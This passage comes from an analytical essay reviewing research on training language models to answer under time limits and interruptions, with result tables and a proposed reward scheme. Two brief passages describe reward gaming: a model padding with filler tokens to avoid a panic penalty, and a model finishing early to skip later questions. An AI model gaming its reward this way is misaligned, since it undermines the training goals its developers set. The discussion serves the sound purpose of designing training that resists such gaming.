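Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, gave models a tool that reports the elapsed time. They first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate solutions written under various time limits, including a million from a larger Qwen model that had the timer. Reinforcement learning came next. A late answer scored zero and a wrong answer on time earned a small fixed reward. A correct answer on time earned more, plus a bonus in proportion to

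U = sin(π/2 × t/T)

where t is the time taken and T the limit. U is 0.16 for a model that uses a tenth of its time, 0.71 for half and 0.99 for nine tenths. The bonus therefore discourages instant answers, and it levels off near the deadline so that the model gains almost nothing by cutting it fine.

This reward makes sense when the time is available, but not for someone who wants an answer as soon as possible, because the same correct answer earns more if it comes later. But the trained model, TimelyLM-8B, didn't always use all its time. In one example, it had 5.31 seconds to find the height of a cylinder. It checked the timer after 0.54 seconds and again after 1.36, noted that there was plenty of time left, and gave the right answer without using all of it.

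The hardest test allowed three quarters of the time that a problem had taken without a limit:

| Problems | On time, Qwen3-8B | On time, TimelyLM-8B | Correct, Qwen3-8B | Correct, TimelyLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 30.0% | 53.3% | 26.7% | 33.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.0% | 52.0% | 20.0% | 36.0% |
| MATH | 48.0% | 56.0% | 42.0% | 52.0% |

The AIME percentages are consistent with a set of 30 problems. If there were 30, the trained model finished seven more problems on time but got only two more right. Finishing on time helped much more on MATH, where most on-time answers were correct.

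Most of the improvement in punctuality came from imitation. It raised the on-time rate on AIME from 30.0% to 46.7%, and reinforcement learning added another 6.6 points, or about two problems. On MATH, reinforcement learning added nothing. Reinforcement learning without time limits undid much of the gain from imitation, lowering the on-time rate on AIME to 33.3%. *BAGEN* (2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning improved a model's estimates of its budget only after suitable supervised training, and collapsed without it.

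Ma and colleagues also write that time limits forced GPT-5.1 into extremely short reasoning, which lowered its scores. But their figures for the tightest limit on MATH suggest that all its errors there came from lateness rather than panic. At that limit, 34% of GPT-5.1's answers were on time and 34% were correct. Since late answers counted as wrong, every answer that arrived on time must have been right.

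### A world that doesn't wait

Some methods, such as L1 and BudgetThinker, train models to keep their reasoning to a length set in advance. This doesn't suit situations where the right amount of thinking changes from moment to moment. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained Qwen3-4B on two simple games of this kind. In Frogger, the model has to cross a board full of moving cars, and in Snake, it has to eat five pieces of food without hitting a wall, a boulder or its own body.

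The game moves on after a fixed number of tokens, whether or not the model has chosen a move. If the model is still reasoning, it makes no move of its own that turn, and in Frogger a car may hit it. Fewer tokens per turn mean more time pressure. The researchers added each new state of the board to the model's unfinished reasoning, so that it could change its plan before acting rather than choose a move that was safe only on an earlier board.

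They also raised the pressure gradually. For the fastest game, the number of tokens per turn fell from 1,600 to 50 over 640 training steps, changing every 40 steps. At step n it was

1,600 × ρ^⌊n/40⌋, where ρ = (50/1,600)^(40/640) = (1/32)^(1/16) ≈ 0.805

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number. Each stage kept about 80.5% of the previous stage's tokens. The model had 1,288 tokens per turn after the first change, about 283 halfway through training, and 62 in the last stage before the schedule reached 50. Equal steps of 97 tokens would have been much harsher at the end, with the last step cutting the limit by two thirds, from 147 to 50.

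At 400 tokens per turn, the method did about as well as the strongest alternative, which used budget forcing during training to make the model move whenever it reached the limit. At 50 tokens, the differences were large:

| Method | Reward lost between 400 and 50 tokens, familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues' method | 18% | 31% |
| Training with budget forcing | 43% | 54% |
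| AgileThinker (a second process picks moves from unfinished reasoning) | 60% | 52% |
| Ordinary training, where the game waits | At least 97% | At least 97% |

The researchers also recorded how the models failed. These are the results at 50 tokens for an unfamiliar version of Frogger, in which the model has to cross the board and return:

| Training | Failed by not acting in time | Failed by making a bad move | Won |
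|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With budget forcing | 0.0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| Schneider and colleagues' method | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

With ordinary training, the model reasoned carefully but never acted in time. With budget forcing, the model always acted but usually chose badly, much as reasoning models do when forced to stop too soon. The combined method reduced both kinds of failure but did not eliminate either.

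The model played worse when it trained at full speed from the start than when the speed increased gradually. On the familiar Snake tasks at 50 tokens, it earned 0.60 of the possible reward without the gradual schedule and 0.85 with it. On the unfamiliar Snake task at the same speed, the schedule raised the reward only from 0.57 to 0.60, so part of the benefit may not carry over to new tasks under severe time pressure. Adding new boards to the unfinished reasoning helped most at 200 tokens, where it raised the reward on familiar tasks from 0.56 to 0.94.

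The researchers seem to have trained a separate model for each speed they tested. If so, Zavidnyi and colleagues' results suggest that the model trained for 50 tokens might play no better with 400. The method also requires control over the speed of the world during training, and it has been tested only once, with a small model in two games.

Still, of these methods, this one is the most similar to interrupting a model's reasoning, because new text keeps arriving while the model thinks, and the model learns when to keep thinking and when to act. But the model can see from a new board what has changed, while a speed-up instruction is only a request to hurry.

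### Removing answers that come too soon

In *STEERSEARCH*, Thakur, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained search agents on interruptions that look more like messages from a user. In one example, the model finds that Louis Dunbar played for the Harlem Globetrotters, and the user then interrupts to ask how many countries the team has played in. A model trained only on fixed questions may look up the right evidence for the new question but still answer the earlier one.

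The timing of the interruptions varied, so the model couldn't learn a schedule. When the model gave a final answer before the last question had arrived, the software deleted that answer from the conversation and excluded its tokens from the calculation that updates the model, but kept the earlier reasoning and search results. Thakur and colleagues reason that without this step, the model could learn to finish early and skip the later questions. In a separate test, leaving completed answers in the conversation did more harm than leaving outdated reasoning, particularly with Qwen3-4B.

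Compared with training on fixed questions, the method raised average accuracy on interrupted questions from 11.1% to 31.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 36.6% to 44.6% for Qwen3-4B. Accuracy on uninterrupted questions stayed about the same or rose slightly.

The deletion rule wouldn't transfer directly to panic. In SteerSearch, any answer before the last question is premature by definition. After a speed-up instruction, an early answer may be what the user wants, so training has to score it instead of discarding it. Excluding an answer also doesn't penalize it. When Zavidnyi and colleagues excluded attempts that hit the limit, the model still learned to reason too briefly, presumably because the remaining successful attempts were short.

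### Training on speed-up instructions

Wu and colleagues suggest training models on simulated interruptions, rewarding correct answers and penalizing panic, reasoning leakage and self-doubt. None of the methods above does this, because they set time limits before the reasoning begins and interrupt the model only to give it a new board or question.

A direct penalty for panic could backfire. Under the 1% rule, a model with 30,000 tokens left could avoid the penalty by writing 300 tokens of filler before closing its trace. The model would also lose reward for stopping at once when its answer was already complete.

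A better reward would penalize extra tokens and let the model decide when to stop. Researchers could cut a model's own traces at random points, insert a speed-up instruction, and subtract, say, one percentage point of reward for every 100 further tokens, including those in the answer. A 50-token check, like the one GPT-OSS skipped in the lottery problem, would then be worth making if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than half a point. A second solution of 10,000 tokens would never be worthwhile, because it would lose 100 points. Where the instruction gives a deadline, a late answer would score zero, and the deadline would vary between attempts. Some attempts would have no speed-up instruction and a high token limit, so that the model kept its ability to reason at length.

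The trained model would need to be tested on speed-up instructions in wording it had not seen in training, and on ordinary AIME problems with a 64k-token budget and no interruption. A model that had learned to always reason briefly might do well on the first test, but it would lose accuracy on the second.
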